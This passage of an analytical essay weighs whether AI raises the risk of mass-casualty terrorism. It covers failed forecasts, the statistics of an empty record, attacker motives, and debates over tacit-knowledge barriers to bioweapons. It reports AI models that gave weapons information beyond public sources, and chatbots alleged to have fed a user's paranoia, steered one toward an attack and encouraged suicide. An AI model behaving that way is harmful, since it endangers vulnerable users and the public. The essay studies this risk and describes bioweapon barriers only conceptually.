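Bergen spends most of the article on false alarms, then argues that the present one is different. He cites an August 2026 announcement by Stanford University scientists that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens. He also cites the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 AI models with questions about weapons of mass destruction and found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available and that a third gave "real assistance". Finally, he says the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies instead of politicians.

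The last reason is the weakest. The head of an AI company knows what the models can do but has no special knowledge of terrorists, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. The test of 27 models is better evidence because it measures something, though someone with a useful answer is still far from having a working weapon. Bergen himself writes that making new viruses is "presently highly complex and requires special labs", even though he also writes that terrorists "will likely be able to create pathogens".

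The researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design conventional weapons. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but it shows that the group had moved beyond using AI for propaganda.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Fear after 11 September led to forecasts that can now be checked. According to The National Interest's *The 9/11 Anniversary*, the commentator David Rothkopf asked more than 200 senior executives in business and government for their views, and almost three-quarters thought a major terrorist strike on the United States, worse than 11 September, was likely before the end of 2004. No such strike came. In December 2008, a commission set up by Congress predicted that terrorists would probably use biological or nuclear weapons somewhere in the world within five years, according to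 the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. No large-scale attack with such weapons followed.

The most detailed forecasts come from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), by Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee. He sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. They estimated the chance of four kinds of attack over the next five and ten years: a nuclear attack by a government or terrorists, a terrorist biological attack causing "numerous fatalities", a terrorist chemical attack causing the same, and a radiological attack affecting a large part of a city. The last column below gives the chance that a decade would pass without each attack if the average answer was right.

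| Type of attack | Average for five years | Average for ten years | Chance of none in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16 per cent | 29 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Biological | 20 per cent | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Chemical | 20 per cent | 31 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Radiological | 27 per cent | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of these attacks happened in the ten years or in the years after, and they judge the panel's predictions to be poor. That is clearly true of the respondents who were certain of an attack, including at least one who put the ten-year chance of a nuclear attack at 100 per cent. It is less clearly true of the averages, because the table shows that even if the average answer was exactly right, each attack was more likely not to happen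 than to happen.

The four forecasts together did worse. Lugar put the chance of at least one of these attacks within ten years as high as 70 per cent, which leaves a 30 per cent chance of none. If that risk had continued for a second decade, the chance of 20 years without any of these attacks would have been 9 per cent. Such an outcome is surprising, but it does not prove the forecast wrong.

The panel's forecasts of nuclear proliferation are better evidence that it was too pessimistic. Lugar also asked how many new countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. At most one country, North Korea, has acquired them since then. These forecasts are about states, but the same people made them at the same time, and the error grows with the length of the forecast.

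Many respondents may also have had no firm view. Booker and colleagues noticed that 16 per cent of the answers on a nuclear attack within ten years fell between 50 and 59 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in each neighbouring range. They suspect that many of these people answered 50 per cent, which can be a way of saying "I don't know". Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most of the 119 later documents that Booker and colleagues found cited its figures as if it were one.

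The pessimists have one good defence, which is that a warning can prevent the thing it warns about. Lugar had helped create the American programme that secured weapons in the former Soviet Union, and nearly four-fifths of the respondents wanted their countries to spend more on such work. If governments stopped an attack because they took the danger seriously, the forecast would look wrong even though the danger had been real. The absence of attacks does not show how often this happened, so the defence is hard to test, and it could excuse any failed forecast.

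### What an empty record can prove

No lone actor has killed 100,000 people in the past 50 years. Suppose that the chance of such an attack was the same in each of those years, and call it p. The chance of 50 years without one is (1 − p)^50. The highest value of p that the record does not make very surprising comes from setting this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p is about 5.8 per cent

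After 50 years without such an attack, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly risk is about 6 per cent. A common shortcut for calculating this bound is to divide three by the number of years, which here gives 3/50. If the yearly risk had been higher than 6 per cent, the chance of 50 years without an attack would have been less than one in twenty.

So the record rules out such an attack having been likely in any given year, but it is consistent with a wide range of yearly risks below 6 per cent. The chance of 50 years without an attack is about 60 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and about 95 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Someone who thought these two risks equally plausible before seeing the record should then favour the lower one by only about three to two.

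The choice between them matters because the higher risk means ten times as many expected deaths. By the same shortcut, it would take 300 years without such an attack to lower the upper bound to 1 per cent, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

An empty record could also mean either that many people tried and all of them failed, or that hardly anybody tried. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This suggests that few people with the skill want to use it that way. If so, we can learn little from the record about how an attempt would go. Even ten attempts that all failed would be consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a success rate as high as 26 per cent.

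### When technology changes

All of these calculations assume that past years are a fair sample of future ones. Harmouch argues that they no longer are, because al-Qaeda has new safe havens, American intelligence agencies can see less than they did, and technologies with both peaceful and military uses are spreading quickly. In Harmouch's view, these changes erode the barriers that once kept such weapons out of the group's reach. If a tool that appeared three years ago has changed the risk, only those three years count, and three years without an attack give an upper bound of 63 per cent on the yearly risk. Nobody proposes a risk that high, but the record since the change is too short to rule it out.

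Critics usually reply that people gave similar warnings about earlier technologies. Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that officials' preoccupation with technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) describe a cycle since 2001 in which speculation by people from neighbouring fields drowns out specialists. They complain that imagined AI-enabled weapons now get the headlines while Russia is using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

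Repeated false alarms are a reason to trust the next alarm less, but they are better evidence about the people who raise alarms than about the technology. Some new technologies did change terrorism. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) traces modern terrorism partly to the invention of dynamite in 1867, and notes that the growth of air travel in the 1960s gave terrorists a spectacular new target.

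The dynamite and airliners in these two examples were already widely available and reliable when terrorists took them up. Glazzard and colleagues find that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap and easy to adapt, and seldom work at the frontier of knowledge. They think chemical, biological and radiological attacks are so rare largely because the weapons are difficult to make and use. If that is right, the important question is whether AI can make this difficult work easy, and we can't answer it from attacks that predate AI tools. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to gradually lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning.

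Past failures may also be less reassuring than they look. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke reject the assumption that every new technology transforms terrorism, but they describe adoption as a process that often begins with clumsy experiments and improves through repetition, so a failed early attempt can be part of learning. They also describe how the Islamic State's bombs became more lethal through years of trial and error, then deteriorated in 2017 because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A group that loses its experts can have to start again, but software that held some of their knowledge would still be available.

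## Who would try

Some attacks never happen because the people able to carry them out don't want to, which keeps the attempt rate low. Researchers can give volunteers a harmless task to test whether an AI system makes somebody more likely to succeed. They know much less about whether it makes people want to kill, because they cannot run an experiment on that.

How many people would try matters just as much, though. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people can carry out an attack, one in 1,000 of them tries each year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success kills 1,000 people.

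| | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 per cent | 100 | 9.6 per cent |
| Attempt rate doubles | 20 | 1 per cent | 200 | 18.2 per cent |
| Success rate doubles | 10 | 2 per cent | 200 | 18.3 per cent |
| Both double | 20 | 2 per cent | 400 | 33.2 per cent |

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model from insurance, in which the total loss is the sum of the losses from a random number of events.

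Doubling the attempt rate would give the police about 20 failed attempts a year to notice instead of 10. Doubling the success rate would hardly change the number of failures, so the first sign of trouble might be a successful attack. The attempt rate also has more room to grow. A success rate of 50 per cent can double only once, while an attempt rate of one in 1,000 could double nine times and nearly half of the people able to attack would still not try.

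### Why ability and motive rarely meet

The biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack.

Holden Karnofsky bases part of his case for AI safeguards in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) on how few people have both the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon and the wish to use it. Only a small share of the population has the expertise alone. He argues that a possible future AI model that could do the work of an expert adviser would give that expertise to any determined user. He also allows that good enough controls on materials could make such weapons infeasible even with expert advice.

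Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, goes further in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests that the people most able to kill on a vast scale may be less likely than others to want to. He imagines such a person with a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. AI would break this correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the expert's ability.

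Such a correlation has several plausible causes. Years of training require patience and stability, so many people who lack them drop out or never start. Those who finish have a career to lose. Specialists also tend to work among colleagues, who may notice if one of them starts to behave strangely. A novice who got the skill from an AI system would bypass the training, the career and the colleagues.

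Some invented numbers illustrate how much this could matter. Karnofsky quotes an estimate from testimony to the US Congress that about 30,000 people have the skill to make one class of dangerous agent, and warns that others might put the number lower. Suppose that one person in a million wants to kill without limit, which is close to Bostrom's guess, and that experts are no different from anybody else. The expected number of experts with that wish is then 0.03, so there is probably none. If experts are one-tenth as likely as other people to have it, the expected number falls to 0.003. If AI gave the same skill to eight million people who resemble the general population, the expected number with both the skill and the wish would rise to eight.

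In that example, the number of able people grows about 270-fold, but the number who are both able and willing grows about 2,700-fold. The extra factor of ten arises because ability and willingness are no longer correlated. AI could therefore raise the attempt rate by changing who is able, even if nobody becomes more willing.

There is little evidence for a negative correlation. Amodei relies mostly on rare exceptions, above all Ted Kaczynski, who avoided capture for nearly 20 years. His case shows that an intelligent person can be hard to catch. But his doctorate was in mathematics and his bombs killed three people, so he is not an example of an expert in a dangerous field who turned to mass murder.

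Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is evidence on the other side. Amodei replies that if success takes great ability, those who succeed will be able people even if most able people are peaceful. This is sound for difficult attacks, but most terrorist attacks are not difficult, so it can't be the whole explanation. Organisations may also choose capable recruits. If so, their members' education is weak evidence about lone actors, who don't go through that selection.

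### Why insiders are the exception

An insider already has the skill and lacks only a motive, which can develop later. Someone who is stable and content when an employer vets them may become ill, lose a promotion or come to hate the institution ten years later. The anthrax letters were a case of this kind, if the FBI's conclusion is correct.

AI changes less for insiders than for novices, although Amodei worries that it could let experts cause even more destruction than they can now.

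### Motives for killing without limit

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to end humanity or bring down civilisation everywhere. Some may be so depressed or traumatised that they want to take everyone with them, as in a murder-suicide. Others may have delusions of being ordered to end the world, or beliefs that make sense only to themselves.

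An individual's motive can be entirely personal, but a group needs one that its members share. People join violent groups for all sorts of reasons, including family loyalty, love and excitement, and few of these would lead anyone to accept the destruction of the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman find three sets of beliefs that might:

- *Cathartic utopianism* is the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Only believers who think they must bring about the end themselves are dangerous, since the rest are content to wait for it. Aum Shinrikyo belongs here.
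- *Extreme environmentalism*, in this sense, holds that humanity or its civilisation must go so that the rest of nature can survive. A group called the Gaia Liberation Front described humans as an "alien species". Kaczynski would have been satisfied with the end of industrial civilisation.
- *Strong negative utilitarianism* is the view that reducing suffering matters above all else. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that it seems to favour a "benevolent world-exploder", who would end all suffering by painlessly ending all life. Smart meant this as an objection, and Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted the view.

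They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. A large part of the reason is that harm on that scale is currently much harder for one person to cause than for a group. If AI systems could replace the other members, an attacker would no longer need an ideology that others share, so people with a much wider range of private motives could pose a threat.

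The reassurance is also weaker for smaller catastrophes. Someone who hates one city, religion or nation might want to kill 100,000 people, and such hatreds are far more common than the wish to kill everybody.

### Why most violent groups want something else

Most terrorists use violence to get something, such as territory, a change of government or the release of prisoners, so they want an audience to survive the attack and respond. Subrahmanian and the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman note that even the Islamic State had supporters it would not have wanted to harm in large numbers. Rees feared loners more than groups for much the same reason.

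People without a constituency are the exception. The FBI now uses the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people driven mainly by hatred of society and a desire for its collapse. Subrahmanian and Byman consider these people and apocalyptic cults the greater danger because many of them want mass casualties and have no supporters to protect.

People who want to cause mass casualties may still not be willing to spend months on a difficult project. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument, and one he has rarely seen raised, is that violent people may not use AI for this purpose. Most are disturbed and unpredictable, many have fantasies of fighting like soldiers, and few have much patience. He considers this "very flimsy protection", since motives change and someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has to succeed only once. Ideological terrorists can also be patient,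 as the hijackers of 11 September were.

He also observes that styles of murder spread like fads. Serial killing was common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in later decades. He knows of no new technology that explains the change, and thinks that killers copied one another. This suggests that violent people may not take up an available method for decades, so a new capability could go unused for a long time. But it also fits Bostrom's expectation that one attack would give others the idea, in which case the attempt rate could jump. Amodei would bet against an attack coming as soon as one became widely possible.

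### What AI does to intent

AI might also change what people want. In the past, people often joined extremist movements through friends, relatives or a persuasive recruiter. Subrahmanian and Byman expect chatbots to fill some of these roles, because they can answer questions, agree with a grievance and keep a lonely person talking for months. They warn against simple causal claims, since most isolated people never become terrorists and extremist material rarely makes anyone violent.

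Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study radicalisation, make a related distinction between radical opinions and radical action. Many people with extreme views never do anything violent, and some people who commit violence don't hold very firm views. A chatbot that makes a million people angrier might therefore produce very few additional attackers. Evidence that AI can change people's opinions doesn't show how many of them would act on those opinions.

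Anger about AI may also motivate violence. In April 2026, prosecutors accused a 20-year-old man of throwing a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Days earlier, somebody had shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and the shooter left a note reading "No Data Centers". In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the biosecurity writer Olvera raises the possibility that large economic upheavals could increase the number of disgruntled people interested in biological weapons. The few attacks linked to anger about AI so far have targeted particular people, which is very different from wanting to kill thousands of strangers.

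### Attackers who used chatbots

Several people who committed or planned violence in 2025 and 2026 had used chatbots. The table summarizes these cases as the American magazine Mother Jones reported them in April 2026. Its death counts exclude the attackers and the man in the Florida lawsuit.

| Case | Deaths | What is established | What is alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | 0 | The attacker consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI said it gave public information and warnings | Whether he could have acted without it |
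| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | 2 | Chat logs from a prosecutor's office show practical questions minutes before the shooting | Whether the suspect is guilty, and whether the answers made a difference |
| School stabbing in Finland, May 2025 | 0 | Court documents describe hundreds of queries over nearly four months | Whether the chatbot strengthened his intent |
| Killing in Connecticut, August 2025 | 1 | A man killed his mother and himself | A lawsuit claims that ChatGPT fed his paranoid beliefs |
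| Florida lawsuit, March 2026 | 0 | A man who used Google's Gemini killed himself | The suit claims that Gemini brought him close to an armed attack near Miami's airport and then encouraged his suicide |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada, February 2026 | 8 | OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, and found a second account after the shooting | What the chatbot answered, since the logs are not public |

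These cases show that violent people use chatbots. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million users, about a tenth of the world's population, so many attackers would have used a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on violence. To show that chatbots raise the attempt rate, researchers would have to find that users commit more attacks than otherwise similar people who don't use chatbots, and nobody has made that comparison.

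It is also hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed to an individual's violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had been hospitalized against her will, had set a fire at home and was known to the police, so she might have become violent without a chatbot. The case has started a dispute about when companies should report users to the police.

Threat assessment specialists see more cases than the public does, and several told Mother Jones that dangerous cases involving chatbots are increasing. One described about half a dozen recent cases in which technical answers made insecure people feel powerful. Andrea Ringrose, a specialist in Vancouver, described "facilitated fixation", in which a vulnerable person gets both approval and a plan from the same conversation. If they are right, AI can make people both more likely to attempt an attack and more likely to succeed.

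Threat assessors' evidence deserves some weight because they can compare these cases with earlier ones. But most of it is confidential, and they see only people who have already alarmed somebody. They won't hear about it if a chatbot talks someone out of violence or persuades them to call a crisis line. Overall, chatbots could increase violent intent, reduce it or have almost no effect on it.

### More help with familiar attacks

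None of these cases involved even the tens of deaths in the lowest casualty band, let alone 100,000. They fit the view that AI will mostly help people commit the kinds of violence that already occur. Subrahmanian and Byman expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, with no great increase in sophisticated attacks. Ryan Brobst, a defence analyst, argues in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and neglected the likelier danger of more effective conventional attacks. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year by conventional means. He writes that the cumulative effect would be devastating if attacks that now kill 14 people began to kill 130.

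Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, argues that AI doesn't yet give attackers much reason to switch from familiar means. Attackers weigh drawbacks and benefits, and AI makes familiar means easier to use as well.

The usual reply is that the most likely attacks may not cause the most expected deaths. Suppose terrorists kill 5,000 people a year and AI raises that by a tenth, which adds 500 deaths. If AI also raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 2,000, that would add another 500 expected deaths. Nobody could detect a change that small from the record of past attacks. Carpenter and colleagues call inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". An analyst who counted only the cases in the table above would be making that mistake.

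The reply also has a weakness, because a large enough imagined death toll can outweigh any amount of evidence. If the probability of the catastrophe is one in 2,000, the two dangers are equal. At one in 200 the catastrophe matters ten times as much, and at one in 20,000 it matters a tenth as much. Brobst reasonably asks companies to consider probability as well as magnitude, but that does not settle which danger deserves more attention when the probability is this uncertain.

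Olvera's argument from costs and benefits also depends on what the attacker wants. Most attackers can achieve their goals well enough by familiar means. For the rare person who wants as many deaths as possible, the same reasoning favours whatever could kill the most people, and the difficulty of doing it has been the obstacle.

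## Why skill, materials and organisation have limited lone actors

Social scientists who study weapons programmes say that killing on the largest scale is difficult because it requires skill, materials and organisation. How much these barriers matter depends on whether the harm continues after the attacker stops.

### Harm that stops and harm that spreads

Most physical attacks cause bounded harm, meaning the harm stops when the attack does. To kill many more people, the attacker usually needs more time, equipment or helpers, and each of these gives someone another chance to notice the plan.

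Self-spreading harm continues after the attacker has stopped. The main physical example is contagious disease, where the outcome depends on R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. If R stays below 1, the outbreak dies out, and each initial case leads to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases, which is ten if R is 0.9. If R stays at 2, a single case leads to more than 100,000 after sixteen rounds of spread. In practice, spread slows as people become immune, avoid one another and get treatment. Many diseases also kill only a small share of those who catch them.

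The debate about 100,000 deaths or more therefore centres on self-spreading harm, whose toll depends mostly on everybody else's defences. The toll of a bounded attack is limited by what one person can put together. Nuclear weapons are the main exception among bounded attacks, because a single explosion can kill 100,000 people or more.

### Nuclear weapons and scarce material

Governments have kept individuals from getting nuclear weapons largely by controlling fissile material, which sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Making it takes industrial plants, states hold nearly all of it, and inspectors can count it, so learning how a bomb works doesn't help someone get the material.

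Nautilus describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory tested whether a few capable physicists could produce a credible nuclear weapon design from unclassified sources. The laboratory picked three who knew nothing about the subject, and they produced such a design on paper. This suggests that secrecy about design was a weaker barrier than control of the nuclear material, but nobody asked the three to build anything.

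Building a nuclear bomb was much harder than physicists had expected. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article in The Independent by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists who studied the history of weapons design. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what even a state needs, including specialists from several fields, processing plants and institutions able to manage a very large project.

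So the material is not the only barrier. But no individual is known to have had enough of it to try, so history cannot show how many people with enough material would have failed for lack of skill.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) conclude in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons depend so heavily on skill that they would, in an important sense, be "uninvented" if all design work stopped and the designers had no successors. Anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover much of the craft. The skill barrier can therefore rise when people stop practising and fall as more people learn, while the security of a guarded stock of material doesn't depend on how many people study physics.

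Suppliers can screen orders for biological materials, but biology has no exact equivalent of fissile material, because living things reproduce. Scholars who emphasise tacit knowledge think many analysts were wrong to conclude from this that biological weapons must be cheap and easy to make.

### Why documents and money did not transfer a capability

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) distinguishes three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, as when a cook forgets to mention in a recipe that her oven runs hot. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, like riding a bicycle, which every learner has to practise. Communal tacit knowledge develops among specialists who work together,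 and none of them has all of it.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that gathering the right information and experts is not enough to produce a biological weapon. For a later book of the same name, she compared five programmes: the large ones of the United States and the Soviet Union, and the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She interviewed former participants and spent two years on fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had some of its facilities.

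*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a Soviet case in which an institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant needed five years to produce the weapon. Even with the instructions, the samples and a superpower's funding, its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. The staff also had to adapt the instructions to their own site, and the weapon they eventually made differed from the original.

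Legitimate science has the same problem. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply, describes a controversial virus study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out. The published article was eight pages long. The roundtable also mentions that the United States had trouble remaking a material for its nuclear warheads in the early 2000s, after experienced staff had retired.

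The other half of her argument is about organisation. Each stage of a weapons programme needs different specialists, and someone has to coordinate their work. Secrecy makes this harder, because leaders who fear discovery keep teams apart and value loyalty over competence. Iraq replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. In the Soviet Union, political interference and secrecy led some staff to fake results.

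Kathleen Vogel reached similar conclusions by studying the people who assess such threats. For *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* she interviewed members of the intelligence community and examined cases including the Soviet programme, the supposed mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq, and two experiments in synthetic genomics. In a 2013 lecture that Angeli Patel wrote up, Vogel argued that analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that people need to use it.

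James Revill and Catherine Jefferson applied Collins's categories to past weapons programmes and to modern biology. They too conclude that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts people's view of the threat. But they also find that information and communications technology has already eroded some of the tacit-knowledge barrier, so even researchers who emphasise that barrier don't all regard it as fixed.

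### How far five programmes can be a guide

The political scientist Jacques Hymans objects in a review that the book never clearly defines success. A programme may disappoint its generals and still be very dangerous. He notes that a Soviet facility accidentally released a lethal agent in 1979, years before the date the book gives for the weapon being ready for large-scale testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an agent is not a weapon, and that a weapon works only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the other three failed.

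Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as she describes. She answers that some directors overcame the system's faults. That may well be true, but it makes her theory harder to test, because a badly managed programme can fail or succeed without contradicting it.

The evidence from organisations also applies only partly to a lone actor. One person has no rival departments, frightened subordinates or colleagues who need the work explained, so some of the problems that slowed these programmes would disappear. But that person would also have no colleagues to learn from and would need the skills of every specialist. The evidence about skill therefore applies better to a lone actor than the evidence about management.

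Hymans calls the lone terrorist with a basement weapon of mass destruction "a complete Hollywood fantasy", which is a stronger claim than the book makes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself considers biological weapons very difficult but feasible, and warns that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

### The case that people can learn without a mentor

The most direct challenge to the argument comes from scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues object to treating all practical skills as a single barrier. They place skills on a spectrum from routine execution to expert judgement. They accept that expert judgement, which often takes years and a mentor to develop, is a real obstacle for novices. But they argue that people can learn routine skills in weeks from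 widely available resources, and that a dangerous outcome may not require expert judgement.

Jia and colleagues argue that basic competence is common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the genetic engineering competition iGEM each year. Many people can learn these skills, but most of those counted had teachers. Jefferson and colleagues used the same competition to argue the opposite, finding that student teams relied on guidance from senior staff, repeated many failed experiments and soon divided the work by specialism. One student gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics.

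Amateurs who work at home are better evidence for SecureBio's view because they have less supervision. But they are self-selected, and those who write about their projects are probably the ones whose projects worked.

Researchers disagree about whether new tools make skill unnecessary. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Participants at a workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues replied that engineers assemble aeroplanes from standard, well-understood parts, but this doesn't mean that any member of the public can build one and fly it. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of a podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that new tools also create problems that take new expertise to solve.

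The comparison with aircraft works better for making a technology than for using it. Cameras are much more complicated than they were a century ago but much easier to use, because the manufacturer's skill is built into them. Each laboratory tool has to be checked to see whether it is more like a camera or an aeroplane, and the people who make general claims often have an interest in the answer. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, argue that organisations promoting synthetic biology prefer to ignore tacit knowledge because acknowledging it would make the field look less revolutionary, and that organisations managing biological threats prefer to ignore it because acknowledging it would make the threat look smaller. Scholars who have built careers on studying tacit knowledge have an incentive to emphasise it.

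The newest argument is that AI guidance can replace a mentor. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises a paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, who want analysts to stop presuming that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They argue that it consists of separate abilities, and that a model could put useful guidance on each into words. Harvard's Belfer Center also expects language models to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and give tailored advice in real time.

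Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway. He had no real scientific training, but he used online sources to teach himself a long and technically demanding process, and solved unexpected problems along the way. His case shows that an untrained person working alone can acquire practical skill. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people who give up seldom become case studies. The harm from his attack was also limited in scale, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms are harder to work with because they change and are sensitive to handling.

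She has two replies to the argument about AI guidance. The first is that a novice cannot tell when the advice is wrong. The second is that even perfect advice is explicit knowledge, which gives the reader no manual skill or feel for local conditions. The first reply weakens as models make fewer mistakes. The second should hold up longer, but it also applies to books and to much of what a human teacher says, and people learn from both by practising. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper, argues that people can acquire tacit skills by trial and error alone, but that this is an inefficient substitute for a mentor. It is still unclear how much of that inefficiency good advice removes.

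### A chain of six stages

Some of the disagreement comes from how the chances of completing each stage multiply. Imagine a project with six necessary stages, and a person who has a 50 per cent chance of completing each stage once the earlier ones are done. The chance of completing all six is 0.5 to the power of 6, or 1.6 per cent. If a new tool makes one stage certain, the chance doubles to 3.1 per cent. If the tool instead raises all six stages to 80 per cent, the chance becomes 26 per cent.

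Another project might have five easy stages, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and one stage with a 2 per cent chance. Its overall chance of success is 1.5 per cent, almost the same as before, but help would affect it very differently.

| Change | Six stages at 50 per cent | Five at 95 per cent, one at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| The hardest stage becomes certain (any stage, in the even chain) | 3.1 per cent | 77 per cent |
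| The other five become certain | 50 per cent | 2 per cent |

People who believe in a single decisive barrier, as in the uneven chain, will be alarmed by any tool that removes it, while those who believe in many moderate barriers, as in the even chain, will find the same tool unimpressive. Past failures don't show which view is right, because both projects fail about 98 times in 100.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticises threat assessments for considering only one stage. If the real chain resembles the even one, where every stage is equally hard, she is right that a tool for a single stage changes little. But moderate help at every stage of the even chain raises the chance of success from 1.6 to 26 per cent. Her argument is therefore reassuring about specialised tools but much less so about a general adviser, unless the adviser's help fails to carry over into practice.

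Retrying failed stages also raises the chance of success. In the even chain, a person who can try each stage up to three times has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing any one stage and a 45 per cent chance of passing all six. This works only if the person can tell when a stage has failed, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts a novice can. Retrying also takes time and risks attention. If every try carried a one in ten chance of discovery, the chance of passing all six stages would fall from 45 to 17 per cent.

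Average success rates can mislead too. Suppose that half the people who try have a 90 per cent chance at every stage and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. About 27 per cent of them would complete all six stages, nearly all from the abler half. But if separate groups were each tested on one stage, the average success rate would be 50 per cent at each, and multiplying those averages would give only 1.6 per cent.

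### What would favour each side

The best support for critics of the tacit-knowledge barrier would be evidence that untrained people can complete an entire harmless project of comparable difficulty with written or AI guidance but no human teacher. The critics' case would be stronger still if these people did nearly as well as people with a mentor and could tell their failures from their successes.

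Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view would be stronger if such people could do separate tasks but could not combine them or adapt when conditions changed. It would also be stronger if trained scientists with full instructions still needed a visit from the people who wrote them. She calls for researchers to watch what scientists can do with AI in real laboratories and where they get stuck.

A written test cannot decide between the two views, because both sides agree that AI systems can supply facts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "real uplift" to mean an increase in practical ability that lets an untrained person competently perform a complex technical task. The answer may also differ from person to person. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades possible attackers by what they already know, because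 this determines how much help they would need from an AI system. The University of Cambridge expects AI's usefulness to vary with the stage and the user, and calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point".

Both sides can also explain away the results of a trial. Those who see tacit knowledge as a barrier can say that any skill novices master was never really tacit, and their critics can respond to a failure by saying that the next AI model will be good enough. To prevent this, each side would have to specify before the trial which tasks matter, how much time participants get and what success rate would change its mind.

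## Harm through computers, false messages and published knowledge

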